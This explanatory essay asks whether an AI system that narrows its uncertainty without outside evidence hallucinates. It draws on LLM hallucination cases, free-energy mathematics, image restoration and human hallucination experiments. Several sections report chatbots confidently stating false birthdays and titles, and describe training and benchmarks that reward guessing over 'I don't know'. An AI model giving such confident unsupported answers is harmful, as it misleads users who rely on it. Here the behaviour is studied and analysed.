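# Does an AI system that minimises its own uncertainty without outside evidence hallucinate?

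## What does the claim say?

In AI research, a hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported by anything available to the system. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew it. On three tries in May 2025, the chatbot answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

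ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also got Kalai's doctoral dissertation wrong, giving three different incorrect titles and three incorrect years (2002, 2005 and 2007). A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), opens with the question of what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all answered incorrectly, giving a statistical term, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme respectively.

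One explanation is that a system hallucinates if it makes its own model ever more certain without outside evidence to correct it. DeepSeek-V3 had no record of the date to consult, and nothing contradicted it when it gave the date as 3 July.

How informative this claim is depends on what "hallucinates" means. If it means producing output that nothing supports, the claim is close to true by definition, because a system with no outside evidence has no support for anything it produces about the case at hand, even when it guesses correctly. If it means producing false output, the claim could be wrong. A program that gave "1 January" as everyone's birthday would have no evidence about anyone but would still be right about roughly one person in 365. In *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, Rathkopf (2025) makes the related objection that arguments for the inevitability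 of hallucination define it by the model's internal properties alone and leave out what the output is about. The claim is worth testing mainly as a claim about false output.

### The terms

A generative model learns a probability distribution over data and can produce new samples from it. One trained on photographs of cats can draw a cat that never existed, whereas a system that only sorts pictures into cats and dogs cannot. The model's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it receives evidence about the case at hand. For example, someone who knows nothing about Kalai should have a prior that gives each day of the year about a 1 in 365 chance of being Kalai's birthday.

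Two measures describe how spread out a model's guesses are. Variance is for numbers: it is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Guesses of 19, 20 and 21 degrees for tomorrow's temperature have a variance of about 0.7, while guesses of 10, 20 and 30 degrees have the same mean and a variance of about 67. Entropy does the same job when the guesses are words or categories:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

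Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible answer. A model that assigns equal probability to all 365 dates has an entropy of about 8.5 bits, and a model that puts all its probability on one date has an entropy of zero. Entropy does not measure whether an answer is correct. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, a model that goes from 8.5 bits to zero by putting all its probability on 1 January still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right about a random person's birthday.

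Whether the system hallucinates could depend on an external constraint, meaning anything outside the model that can count against its output, such as a birth certificate for a date of birth. An output has grounding when it depends on evidence about the thing it describes. If a chatbot reads Kalai's birthday off a web page, and a different date on the page would have changed the answer, then the answer has grounding. A constraint doesn't guarantee grounding, because a model may have the right document in its context and still answer from its prior.

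"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Predictive calibration is the match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often the outcomes occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Behavioural calibration means that the system answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and abstains when it is below, for example by saying "I don't know".

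Kalai and colleagues turn the behavioural sense into a scoring rule. The question itself states a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 75% a mistake costs three points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving and one that is 60% likely is not.

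A system's probabilities can be calibrated when its behaviour is not, and vice versa. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person might give each date a 1 in 365 chance of being their birthday. Those probabilities are as good as they could be, but if the model names a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If its behaviour were calibrated to any sensible confidence threshold, it would abstain.

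### How a language model gets its expectations

A language model acquires its probability distribution in two stages. During pretraining, engineers run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a real text $x$, so the penalty grows as that probability falls. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically by adjusting the network towards answers that people rate highly. The final system predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns biologists.

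Human text constrained such a model's predictions during pretraining, and human ratings constrained them afterwards. But those constraints came earlier and applied to other cases. When somebody asks about a birthday, a model without a search tool or a document has only the question and what it learned in training. The claim is about that situation, and also about further training without outside text or human ratings.

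### Where the idea comes from

The claim draws on a theory of perception usually called predictive processing. In this theory, the brain continually predicts the signals its senses will deliver, compares the predictions with the signals that arrive, and uses the differences to correct its next guess. The more reliable a signal seems, the more the brain corrects its guess. What a person sees or hears is the brain's current best guess.

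Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, illustrates this with an experiment in which people expected to hear the faint opening of Bing Crosby's "White Christmas" in a recording. A substantial number of them heard the song, though the recording contained only white noise. Clark explains that their expectations led them to hear a signal that was not there, by the same process that lets a listener pick out their own name at a noisy party. Clark therefore calls perception a "controlled hallucination", with the senses supplying the control, and hallucination "uncontrolled perception". The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives much the same account in Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Reality*. Seth holds that normal perception and hallucination both mix predictions with sensory signals, but that in hallucination the signals no longer tie the predictions to their causes in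 the world.

Clark and Seth both put the view forward at a Cambridge conference in June 2017, which Big Questions Online covered in *Is Perception a ‘Controlled Hallucination’?* (2017), but neither of them coined the phrase "controlled hallucination". Seth heard it from the psychologist Chris Frith and, according to Closer To Truth's *Seth’s “Beast Machine” Theory*, traced it to a seminar that Ramesh Jain gave in the 1990s. It was already in use in AI before then. In a tribute to Max Clowes, a British pioneer of computer vision who died in 1981, Sloman (2001) recalls "Perception is controlled hallucination" as a slogan that Clowes defended in earlier work on human and machine vision. Seth and a critic of the theory, Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, both trace the underlying idea to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz.

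Seth's laboratory has also used AI to imitate the effect. The team filmed a busy square on the University of Sussex campus and ran an object-recognition network backwards over the footage, which altered the picture to fit the network's expectations. Because the network was good at telling dog breeds apart, dogs appeared all over the square. The input was complete in this case, but the network's expectations outweighed it.

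Recent papers apply the theory to chatbots. In *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, Barros (2025) argues that brains and language models both fill gaps by prediction, but that language models "lack direct sensory grounding", so they can't confirm or refute their own guesses without something like a database lookup. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) argues that the brain checks what it generates against sensory input, while most AI models have no such feedback path built in. Luthra proposes adding one by splitting perception into modules that test one another's predictions.

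Neither paper tests the idea. Barros compares existing studies of people and machines and runs no experiment. Luthra runs one, but it measures how stable a language model's internal features are after a division into modules, so it doesn't show whether feedback would reduce false statements. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth prefers to say that chatbots "confabulate" rather than "hallucinate", because a human hallucination is an experience.

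The claim also goes beyond both papers. Barros and Luthra describe systems that lack a check, and the claim adds that the system is becoming more certain. Predictive processing does not straightforwardly support this addition. On Clark's account, the brain reduces prediction error, and without a sensory signal there is no error to reduce. Free energy, which the mathematical version of the theory minimises, likewise includes a term for how badly beliefs explain the data. A system that only reduces its own uncertainty has a different and much easier goal, which it could reach without any data.

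### Three readings

The words of the claim fit at least three processes, and evidence that one of them produces falsehoods tells us little about the others.

In the mildest reading of the claim, the system samples from its prior because no data arrive. A date normally follows a question about a birthday, so the model produces a date. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes something similar inside a model. As researchers degraded the input towards pure noise, more of the model's internal "concept units" became active, as if it were finding patterns in the noise. The system need not grow more certain for this to happen, and the DeepSeek case suggests that it had not, because a model that had settled on a date would have repeated it instead of giving three different ones. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation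 in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that no stable belief lies behind them. Three answers are a tiny sample, but this textbook example of hallucination seems to combine confident wording with a wide spread of guesses, which is a problem for a claim that hallucination comes from reducing uncertainty.

A system that narrows its own distribution without data fits the wording of the claim more closely. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 gave 1 January a slightly higher probability than any other date, and engineers trained it to raise the probability of whichever answer was already most likely. After enough rounds it would give 1 January every time. Its entropy would be near zero and its answer no better than before, but a user who asked three times to check would get the same date each time and might well believe it.

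The claim can also describe a system that trains repeatedly on its own output. The model fits the data in the ordinary way, but the data are its own earlier guesses. If a chatbot wrote ten thousand short biographies with invented birthdays and its successor trained on them, the successor would learn those birthdays as if they were recorded facts. If a clerk first checked the biographies against a public register, that would add an external constraint, and the claim would no longer apply. Whether the claim applies to a self-training experiment therefore depends on what, if anything, filtered the output before the model learned from it.

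### Two diagnoses

Researchers who agree that chatbots state falsehoods disagree about what has gone wrong.

Barros and Luthra hold that hallucination is a failure of grounding, in which the model's guesses continue because it gets no evidence about the world that counts against them. The remedy is to give it such evidence through documents, sensors or some other check on its output.

Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is a failure of behavioural calibration, in which a model answers even when it is probably wrong because training and testing reward a guess over "I don't know". They propose scoring answers so that an uncertain model does better by abstaining than by guessing. Since a model can always abstain when it is uncertain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable.

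## What does the mathematics say about reducing uncertainty without data?

Suppose somebody wants to know how warm a room is. Similar rooms have averaged 20 degrees with a variance of 4, so they expect about 20 degrees, give or take 2. Their thermometer, whose readings scatter around the true temperature with a variance of 1, reads 26. According to the mathematical version of predictive processing, the brain minimises a quantity called free energy. Minimising it gives a rule for what the person should believe, with or without the thermometer.

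### Free energy with a reading

Free energy is

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the unknown true temperature and $x$ is the observed reading of 26. The prior $p(z)$ is a bell curve with mean 20 and variance 4, and $q(z)$ is the belief the person ends up with. $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability of a reading of 26 if the true temperature were $z$, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over temperatures, weighted by their probability under $q$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. It is the average of $\log\,[q(z)/p(z)]$ under $q$, and it is zero when the two curves are identical and positive otherwise.

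*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, which applies the theory to social life, calls the divergence "complexity" and the average log probability "accuracy", so free energy is complexity minus accuracy. A belief has low free energy if it makes the reading probable without moving further from the prior than necessary. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) states the same trade-off with the sign reversed, so the log of the evidence for a model is its accuracy minus its complexity.

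The belief with the lowest free energy is the one that Bayes' rule gives. An equivalent way to write the formula shows why:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) - \log p(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the only way to reduce $F$ is to bring the belief closer to $p(z\mid x)$, the posterior, which is what the prior and the reading jointly imply. For bell curves, the reciprocals of the variances add up:

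$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{1} = 1.25, \qquad v = 0.8, \qquad m = 0.8\left(\frac{20}{4} + \frac{26}{1}\right) = 24.8$$

The person should therefore believe that the room is at about 24.8 degrees, with a variance of 0.8. This is closer to the reading than to the prior mean of 20 because the thermometer is more reliable than the prior. The free energy of this belief, using natural logarithms, is 5.3, compared with 20.9 for keeping the prior and 6.2 for copying the thermometer (mean 26, variance 1).

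### Free energy without a reading

If there is no thermometer, there is no $x$ for the belief to explain. The accuracy term drops out and only the complexity term remains:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

This is zero when $q = p$ and positive for any other belief. The person should go on believing what they believed before, with mean 20 and the full variance of 4. (This assumes that the lack of a reading is uninformative. If thermometers tend to break in hot rooms, a broken one is evidence.)

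Becoming more certain would raise the free energy. If the person kept the mean at 20 but cut the variance from 4 to 1, free energy would rise from 0 to 0.32. At a variance of 0.01 it would be 2.50, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. In his lecture slides *The Bayesian brain, free energy and psychopathology*, Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, also writes free energy as an energy term minus the entropy of the belief, so a more spread-out belief has lower free energy, other things being equal.

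Minimising entropy alone has a very different result. For a bell curve, the entropy in bits is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,v)$$

The prior has an entropy of about 3.0 bits and the posterior about 1.9 bits, and entropy keeps falling as the variance $v$ shrinks. A system that minimises entropy ends up with all its belief on one point, whatever the true value is. The mean does not appear in the formula, so entropy is equally low whether that point is at 35 degrees or 20. A system that starts from the prior and narrows around the prior's most probable value will settle on 20.

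The claim therefore fits an entropy minimiser and not a free-energy minimiser, which without data stays exactly as uncertain as it was.

### Does narrowing cause the error?

Suppose that the room really is at 26 degrees. The expected squared error of a guess $g$ about a true value $t$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-t)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[g]-t\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

The first part is the square of the bias, where the bias is the average guess minus the truth. The second is the variance of the guesses. The rule follows from writing $g - t$ as the guess minus the average guess, plus the average guess minus the truth. Squaring this sum gives a cross term that averages to zero.

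| How the system answers | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading, draws a guess from the prior | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No reading, always answers 20 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Reading of 26, draws a guess from the posterior | 1.44 | 0.8 | 2.24 |
| Reading of 26, always answers 24.8 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |

Without a thermometer reading, nearly all the error comes from the bias, which was there before the system narrowed its belief. Narrowing the belief to a point cut the error from 40 to 36, whereas taking a reading cut it to about 2.

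A room at 26 degrees is unlikely under this prior, at three standard deviations from the mean, but narrowing also helps on average. If room temperatures follow the prior, always answering 20 has an expected squared error of 4, while drawing a guess from the prior has one of 8, because the variance of the guesses adds to the variance of the room temperatures.

The same holds when the answers are words. Suppose a model assigns accurate probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible answers. It will be right 40% of the time if it always gives the most probable answer, but only 34% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) if it draws an answer at random according to those probabilities.

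So narrowing removed the visible sign of the error about the room, but it did not cause the error. Someone who asked three times would get 20 each time, instead of answers such as 18, 21 and 23.

Narrowing does cause errors if evidence arrives later. If the system has already cut its variance to 0.01 when it receives a thermometer reading of 26, Bayes' rule gives a mean of 20.06 instead of 24.8, because the system treats its own guess as a hundred times more reliable than the reading. With a variance of exactly zero, no reading could change its estimate.

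### What a sleeping brain could reduce

In *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, Hobson and Friston (2012) use free energy to explain what the brain does during sleep, when it goes for hours without reliable sensory input. In their account, changes in brain chemistry reduce the weight given to sensory error signals. The accuracy term then disappears, as it does when there is no thermometer, and the brain can focus on reducing complexity.

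The brain could then set its beliefs equal to its prior and stop, but Hobson and Friston propose that it changes the prior itself. They treat the connections between neurons as prior beliefs about how the world works, and suggest that sleep prunes the redundant ones. They compare this to a scientist simplifying a model after collecting the data. For example, a model fitted to a month of readings of a room's temperature might adjust for the hour and the day of the week. If the day of the week hardly improved the fit, the scientist could delete that adjustment without taking another reading, and the simpler model would probably predict the next month better.

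The sleeping brain therefore reduces something without new data, but it relies on data it gathered while awake. It also doesn't become more certain about the present. Hobson, Hong and Friston (2014), in *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, distinguish inference, in which neural activity tracks the current state of the world over fractions of a second, from learning, in which connections change over minutes or hours. They hold that sleep improves the connections.

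Dreams, in this account, are close to samples from the prior. Hobson and Friston describe a farmer who dreams of a farm that matches neither their own nor any other the farmer has seen. The farmer still accepts it as their own because no error signals from the eyes contradict it. Hobson and colleagues argue that the brain can simplify its model and still produce highly varied dreams, because a simpler model applies to a wider range of situations and dreaming tries some of them out.

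During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, mammals stop regulating their body temperature, and neurons that normally respond to temperature stop doing so. Hobson and Friston's explanation is that the brain also turns down incoming signals about temperature, so it has no error signals to act on.

This account of sleep is a theory, and its two founding papers are reviews that fit it to existing findings. Hobson and Friston list predictions that brain recordings could test, and concede that their account does not explain how REM sleep differs from slow-wave sleep. If they are right, dreams are unchecked guesses that the dreamer accepts as real. But this doesn't show that growing certainty produces falsehoods, because dreams are varied and the pruning is meant to make waking predictions more accurate.

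### The dark-room problem

Free energy also depends on action. A person who expects 20 degrees and reads 26 can change their mind, or they can open a window until the room is at 20. (A chatbot that gives the wrong birthday doesn't have the second option, because nothing it writes will change the date.)

Critics object that a creature that acts to minimise surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing in it would contradict its predictions. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

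Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what the creature expects. Dark rooms minimise $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensations $s$ taken alone. Free energy concerns $H(s\mid m)$, the average surprise of the sensations given the creature's model $m$. For example, thermometer readings in a cold store that is always at 5 degrees have no entropy. But to somebody with the prior in the thermometer example, the first reading of 5 has a surprise ($-\log p(x)$) of 24.2, compared with 1.7 for a reading of 20. In the same way, a person who expects light, food and company will find a dark room surprising and leave. Friston takes animals that live in caves to have models that predict caves.

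Thornton, as the information theorist, worries that if a theorist can credit a creature with whatever expectations fit its behaviour, then every behaviour minimises surprise and the theory is true by definition. Sun and Firestone make the same objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They note that hunger would not drive a pure surprise-minimiser out of the room, because it is easy to predict that one will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. If people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger there, then they also give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds, and the theory explains nothing. They compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's idea of "self-reinforcement", which Noam Chomsky criticised because it could fit any behaviour.

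Defenders have given two main answers to the dark-room objection. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that creatures have built-in optimistic predictions, such as an expectation of adequate blood sugar that persists through a famine and drives them to look for food. They say the theory becomes testable once someone specifies the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, point out that a creature that plans ahead has to minimise its expected future free energy, which includes a term for expected information gain, so it will accept some surprise now to learn about the world. Lundh (2026), reviewing the recent textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, finds the objection unconvincing and repeats Friston's remark that the first thing a person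 does in a dark room is turn on the light. But Lundh doubts that it makes sense to describe a bacterium's preferences as beliefs.

Friston's reply establishes that minimising free energy is different from minimising entropy. It also makes most of the explanation depend on the prior, a complaint made by Thornton and by Sun and Firestone. The reply doesn't apply to a system that minimises only the entropy of its inputs. That system's objective contains no expectations for the dark room to violate, so the dark room is the best place for it to be.

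### Sharp pictures and blurred ones

Software that restores damaged images is a good test of whether reducing uncertainty without data leads a system to invent detail. The software estimates the original from a noisy or low-resolution picture, and usually many originals could have produced the same damaged picture.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, judge the output by its distortion and its perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference from the true image, often measured by squared error. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images. If it is perfect, an observer can do no better than chance at telling outputs from real images. They prove that, beyond a certain limit, software can improve on one measure only by getting worse on the other.

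The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all the possible originals weighted by their probability. An average of sharp images is usually blurred. If a smudged digit could be a 3 or an 8, the average is a faint mixture of the two. The software can instead draw one possible original at random from the posterior. The result is perfectly realistic, but Blau and Michaeli prove that its expected squared error is exactly twice the minimum. In the thermometer example, the expected squared error under the posterior likewise doubles, from 0.8 for answering 24.8 to 1.6 for drawing a guess from the posterior.

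A crisp eyelash or line of text that was not in the original image therefore comes from sampling, which keeps the spread of the posterior. The posterior average has no spread and looks blurred.

Blau and Michaeli also tested software that picks the single most probable image, which is the closest match to minimising entropy. They added noise to images from a set of about 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. As the noise increased, the software returned more blanks. This is probably because the digits all differ while the blanks are identical, so "blank" had a prior probability of about 1 in 11 and any particular digit image had one of about 1 in 59,000. Once the noise hid the evidence, a blank was the most probable image. Returning a blank for a digit is also a false output, but it leaves detail out instead of inventing it.

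Blau and Michaeli found the trade-off in real systems. They compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs to four times their size, and none combined the lowest error with the highest realism. The most realistic programs had a root-mean-square error nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the most accurate ones, so their mean squared error was nearly double.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, use "hallucination" in this case to mean realistic-looking details that are absent from the true image. They prove that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Their tests on enlarging photographs and filling in missing regions fit the theory, since no program had both low uncertainty and high realism. However, they measure uncertainty by the spread of the restoration errors, so hallucination and uncertainty rise together in their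 results partly by definition.

Realism does not always cost that much. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, show that other methods often achieve perfect realism with less error than posterior sampling, and *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) recommends looking for them. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the formula for squared error:

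$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

$D(P)$ is the lowest possible error at a given gap $P$ between the outputs and real images, where $P = 0$ is perfect realism. $D^*$ is the error of the posterior mean and $P^*$ is its gap. For bell curves with the same mean, the gap is the difference between their standard deviations.

In the thermometer example, true temperatures across many rooms have a standard deviation of 2. The best estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.79, because each is pulled towards 20. The gap is 0.21, so perfect realism raises the error only from 0.8 to about 0.84. Stretching every estimate slightly away from 20 achieves this, so that a reading of 26 gives 25.4 instead of 24.8. This doesn't contradict Cohen and colleagues, who set a stricter standard by requiring outputs to have the right spread for each damaged image, not only across the whole collection.

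Without a thermometer, the best estimate is always 20. The gap is 2, and perfect realism raises the squared error from 4 to 8. Realistic detail adds little error when the evidence is good, because most of the detail comes from the evidence. When there is no evidence, the system has to make up all the detail, and the squared error doubles.

### Which readings survive

The mathematics is consistent with the reading that a system samples from its prior when it receives no data. This explains both the sharp false detail in restored images and the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. How often the output is false depends on the prior. A language model that gives "Paris" a probability of 99% as the capital of France will nearly always answer correctly without consulting a document.

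If the model's probabilities are accurate, settling on the best guess makes errors smaller or less frequent than sampling does, so reducing uncertainty without data does not itself produce falsehoods. It does make an unsupported guess look reliable, and it makes the system harder to correct when evidence arrives.

Minimising free energy does lead to unfounded certainty when a system learns from its own output, because $x$ enters the formula as an observation wherever it came from. Suppose the system draws 21.5 from its prior and then treats that number as a thermometer reading. Bayes' rule gives it a mean of 21.2 and a variance of 0.8, exactly as if the thermometer had read 21.5. But if the system does this in many rooms, its new best guesses will have an expected squared error of 6.56, compared with 4 if it had answered 20 each time.

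## Is the comparison with human hallucination sound?

A person hallucinates when they see, hear or feel something that isn't there. Predictive accounts of the brain explain this with the same rule that gave 24.8 degrees for the room. When the brain gives an expectation too much weight relative to the evidence of the senses, the person perceives what they expected.

Suppose somebody is listening for a faint tone in loud white noise. For a yes-or-no question like this, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

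$$\frac{P(\text{tone}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{no tone}\mid\text{sound})} = \frac{P(\text{tone})}{P(\text{no tone})}\times\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{tone})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{no tone})}$$

If nobody plays a tone, and the noise reaching the listener is four times as likely without a tone as with one, the last fraction is 1/4. A listener who expected a tone on half the trials should now give it a 20% chance. A listener who expected one on 90% of trials starts with odds of 9 to 1 and ends with odds of 9 to 4, which is a 69% chance, and so will probably report a tone.

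*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, which applies Friston's version of the theory to hearing voices, describes two routes to this imbalance. The prior may be overconfident, or the brain may give too little weight to its senses, including to silence. The effect of each depends on the other. If the silence gave evidence of 99 to 1 against a tone, even the listener who expected one 90% of the time would give it only an 8% chance. *Evidence for Reduced Sensory Precision and Increased Reliance on Priors* (Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern from earlier computer simulations, in which strong priors caused hallucinations only when the sensory evidence was imprecise.

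### Tones that nobody played

Psychologists have conditioned people to hear absent sounds since at least the 1940s. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) used this method to test the predictive account on 59 people. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, and 14 had a similar illness but heard none. Another 15 heard voices every day but had no diagnosis, and the last 15 had neither voices nor a diagnosis.

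On each of 360 trials, participants saw a checkerboard, listened to white noise and reported whether it contained a tone. Early trials usually included a tone close to the quietest each participant could hear, so participants learned to expect one with the checkerboard. In later trials, the tone was more often fainter or missing.

All four groups sometimes reported tones that weren't there. The voice-hearers, whether or not they were ill, did so more often and with more confidence than the others. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would detect it about a quarter of the time, which is when a prior should matter most.

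Powers and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to each person's answers. Its parameter $\nu$ is the weight of the prior relative to the sound, with $\nu = 1$ meaning equal weight. The voice-hearers had a significantly higher $\nu$, again regardless of diagnosis.

Larger studies have mostly agreed. *Conditioned Hallucinations and Prior Overweighting Are State-Sensitive Markers of Hallucination Susceptibility* (Kafadar et al., 2022) compared 249 people who hallucinate with 209 who don't. People whose recent hallucinations were more severe made more false reports. When 40 of those who hallucinate repeated the task, their false reports and reliance on priors had changed along with how often they hallucinated.

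Benrimoh and colleagues replaced the tone with a voice speaking a nonsense word such as "dob" or "yag", and tested 88 members of the public. People with recent hallucinatory experiences more often reported hearing a word when none was played, and relied more on their prior expectations. They also needed the voice to be louder to hear it, so weak sensory evidence may have contributed to the false reports as well as strong expectations.

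In *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, a preregistered study of 447 people, Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found the same link between hallucination-proneness, false reports and reliance on priors. The link was weak, with standardised coefficients of about 0.15 for false reports and 0.13 for reliance on priors. Powers is also an author of both the Benrimoh and Martin studies, so they are not fully independent replications.

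A participant might press "yes" without hearing anything. Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus (2026), in *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies*, pooled 15 studies that did not use conditioning, in which 1,391 people listened for a voice in noise. People who hallucinate were more inclined to say that a voice was present, by a little over half a standard deviation, but this could come from perception or from a lower standard for answering "yes". Fry, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*, raise the same doubt about an early experiment whose participants believed that their jobs depended on naming colours correctly. They also note that the results of conditioning have ranged from no effect to at least one hallucination in 95% of participants.

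The best evidence that people really heard something comes from brain scans by Powers and colleagues. Areas that respond to real tones were more active when participants reported hearing a tone that had not been played than when they correctly reported silence. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, still consider the strong-prior theory underspecified, because it usually lacks a precise account of the biology. In the main rival theory, the brain attaches significance to irrelevant events. Researchers have mostly tested the two theories with different tasks, so we can learn little about one from a good result for the other.

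The participants learned their priors from outside evidence. For much of the experiment a tone did accompany the checkerboard, so their expectation of one was accurate. Some people then relied on that expectation too heavily after the tones became rare. This supports the idea that a prior can outweigh the senses, but nobody in these experiments became more certain without data.

### When sight fails

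Charles Bonnet syndrome is a closer match to a system that gets no outside evidence. People with the syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and see detailed things that aren't there, but have no dementia or psychiatric disorder. Nielsen, Bjerager and colleagues (2026), in *Charles Bonnet syndrome in patients referred for cataract surgery*, questioned 391 patients at a Danish hospital and diagnosed it in 11. One saw dragons and goblins, another saw floating, illuminated lampposts, and a third saw still images of relatives, some of them dead. All 11 knew the visions were unreal, but the diagnosis requires this.

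Patients with poorer vision in their better eye were more likely to have the syndrome. Nielsen and colleagues also cite earlier case reports in which the visions stopped after cataract surgery, as one would expect if perception comes back under control when visual evidence is restored. However, doctors may be more likely to publish a case when the treatment works.

Healthy people can hallucinate soon after losing visual input. *A neuroplastic deafferentation hypothesis for bipolar disorder* describes an experiment in which 13 people with normal sight wore blindfolds for five days. Ten had visual hallucinations, ranging from spots of light to faces and landscapes. Most of the ten began hallucinating within 24 hours.

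But losing input isn't enough by itself to cause hallucinations. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of people with low vision have the syndrome. *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain* gives estimates of 7.2% to 31.6% for people with macular degeneration, a common disease of the retina, depending on the type of clinic.

According to *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, the most widely accepted explanation is that the visual cortex becomes overactive to compensate for the missing signals and generates its own images. The exact cause is still unclear.

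David Reichert, Peggy Seriès and Amos Storkey simulated this explanation in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome: Evidence for a Generative Model in the Cortex?* (2013). They used a deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model built from several layers of on-off units. They trained it on simple pictures, such as shapes and handwritten digits, then replaced the pictures with a blank input.

A blank image is still evidence that there is nothing to see, so activity in the network fell at first. But the researchers had given the units a rule, modelled on real neurons, that makes a unit easier to switch on if it stays less active than usual. As the units adjusted, activity recovered, and the upper layers began to represent the kinds of objects the network had learned, although the input was still blank. When the input was only degraded, the same rule helped by making the network's representations more robust.

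The simulation shows that a trained generative model can produce something like the syndrome when it loses its input, but not that the brain works this way. It also gives little support to the claim about uncertainty, because the rule that caused the hallucinations restores the network's level of activity without reducing its uncertainty.

### Objections to the predictive account

Most people who hallucinate see normally most of the time. In *Episodic Visual Hallucinations, Inference and Free Energy*, Collerton, Tsuda and Nara (2024) ask why hallucinations caused by an overconfident prior or poor sensory data would come and go while the damaged eye or brain stays the same. Even among the 4% of people with eye disease who report continual hallucinations, each hallucination is temporary.

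Collerton and colleagues suggest that particular things in the environment trigger some hallucinations and end them. On this view, the brain needs specific outside information for these hallucinations to start and stop, whereas in predictive accounts a lack of such information is a key cause. Collerton and colleagues attribute the onset mainly to faulty discriminative inference, which goes straight from a stimulus to a category, like a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. But they give generative inference the larger role in keeping a hallucination going.

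Some of the Danish cases fit this proposal. One patient saw the lampposts while walking outside, and another saw detailed roads whenever they drove in the evening or at night. A third saw people and a red dog, which disappeared when the patient looked straight at them.

A defender of the predictive account could answer that these cases fit it equally well. Most of the 11 patients hallucinated in the afternoon or evening, when dim light may have weakened the evidence from their eyes. A person driving at night strongly expects to see roads, and looking directly at a red dog gives better evidence of whether it is there. Collerton and colleagues acknowledge that no published study has followed people from normal vision into a hallucination or systematically examined the role of their surroundings, so their objection is an untested hypothesis.

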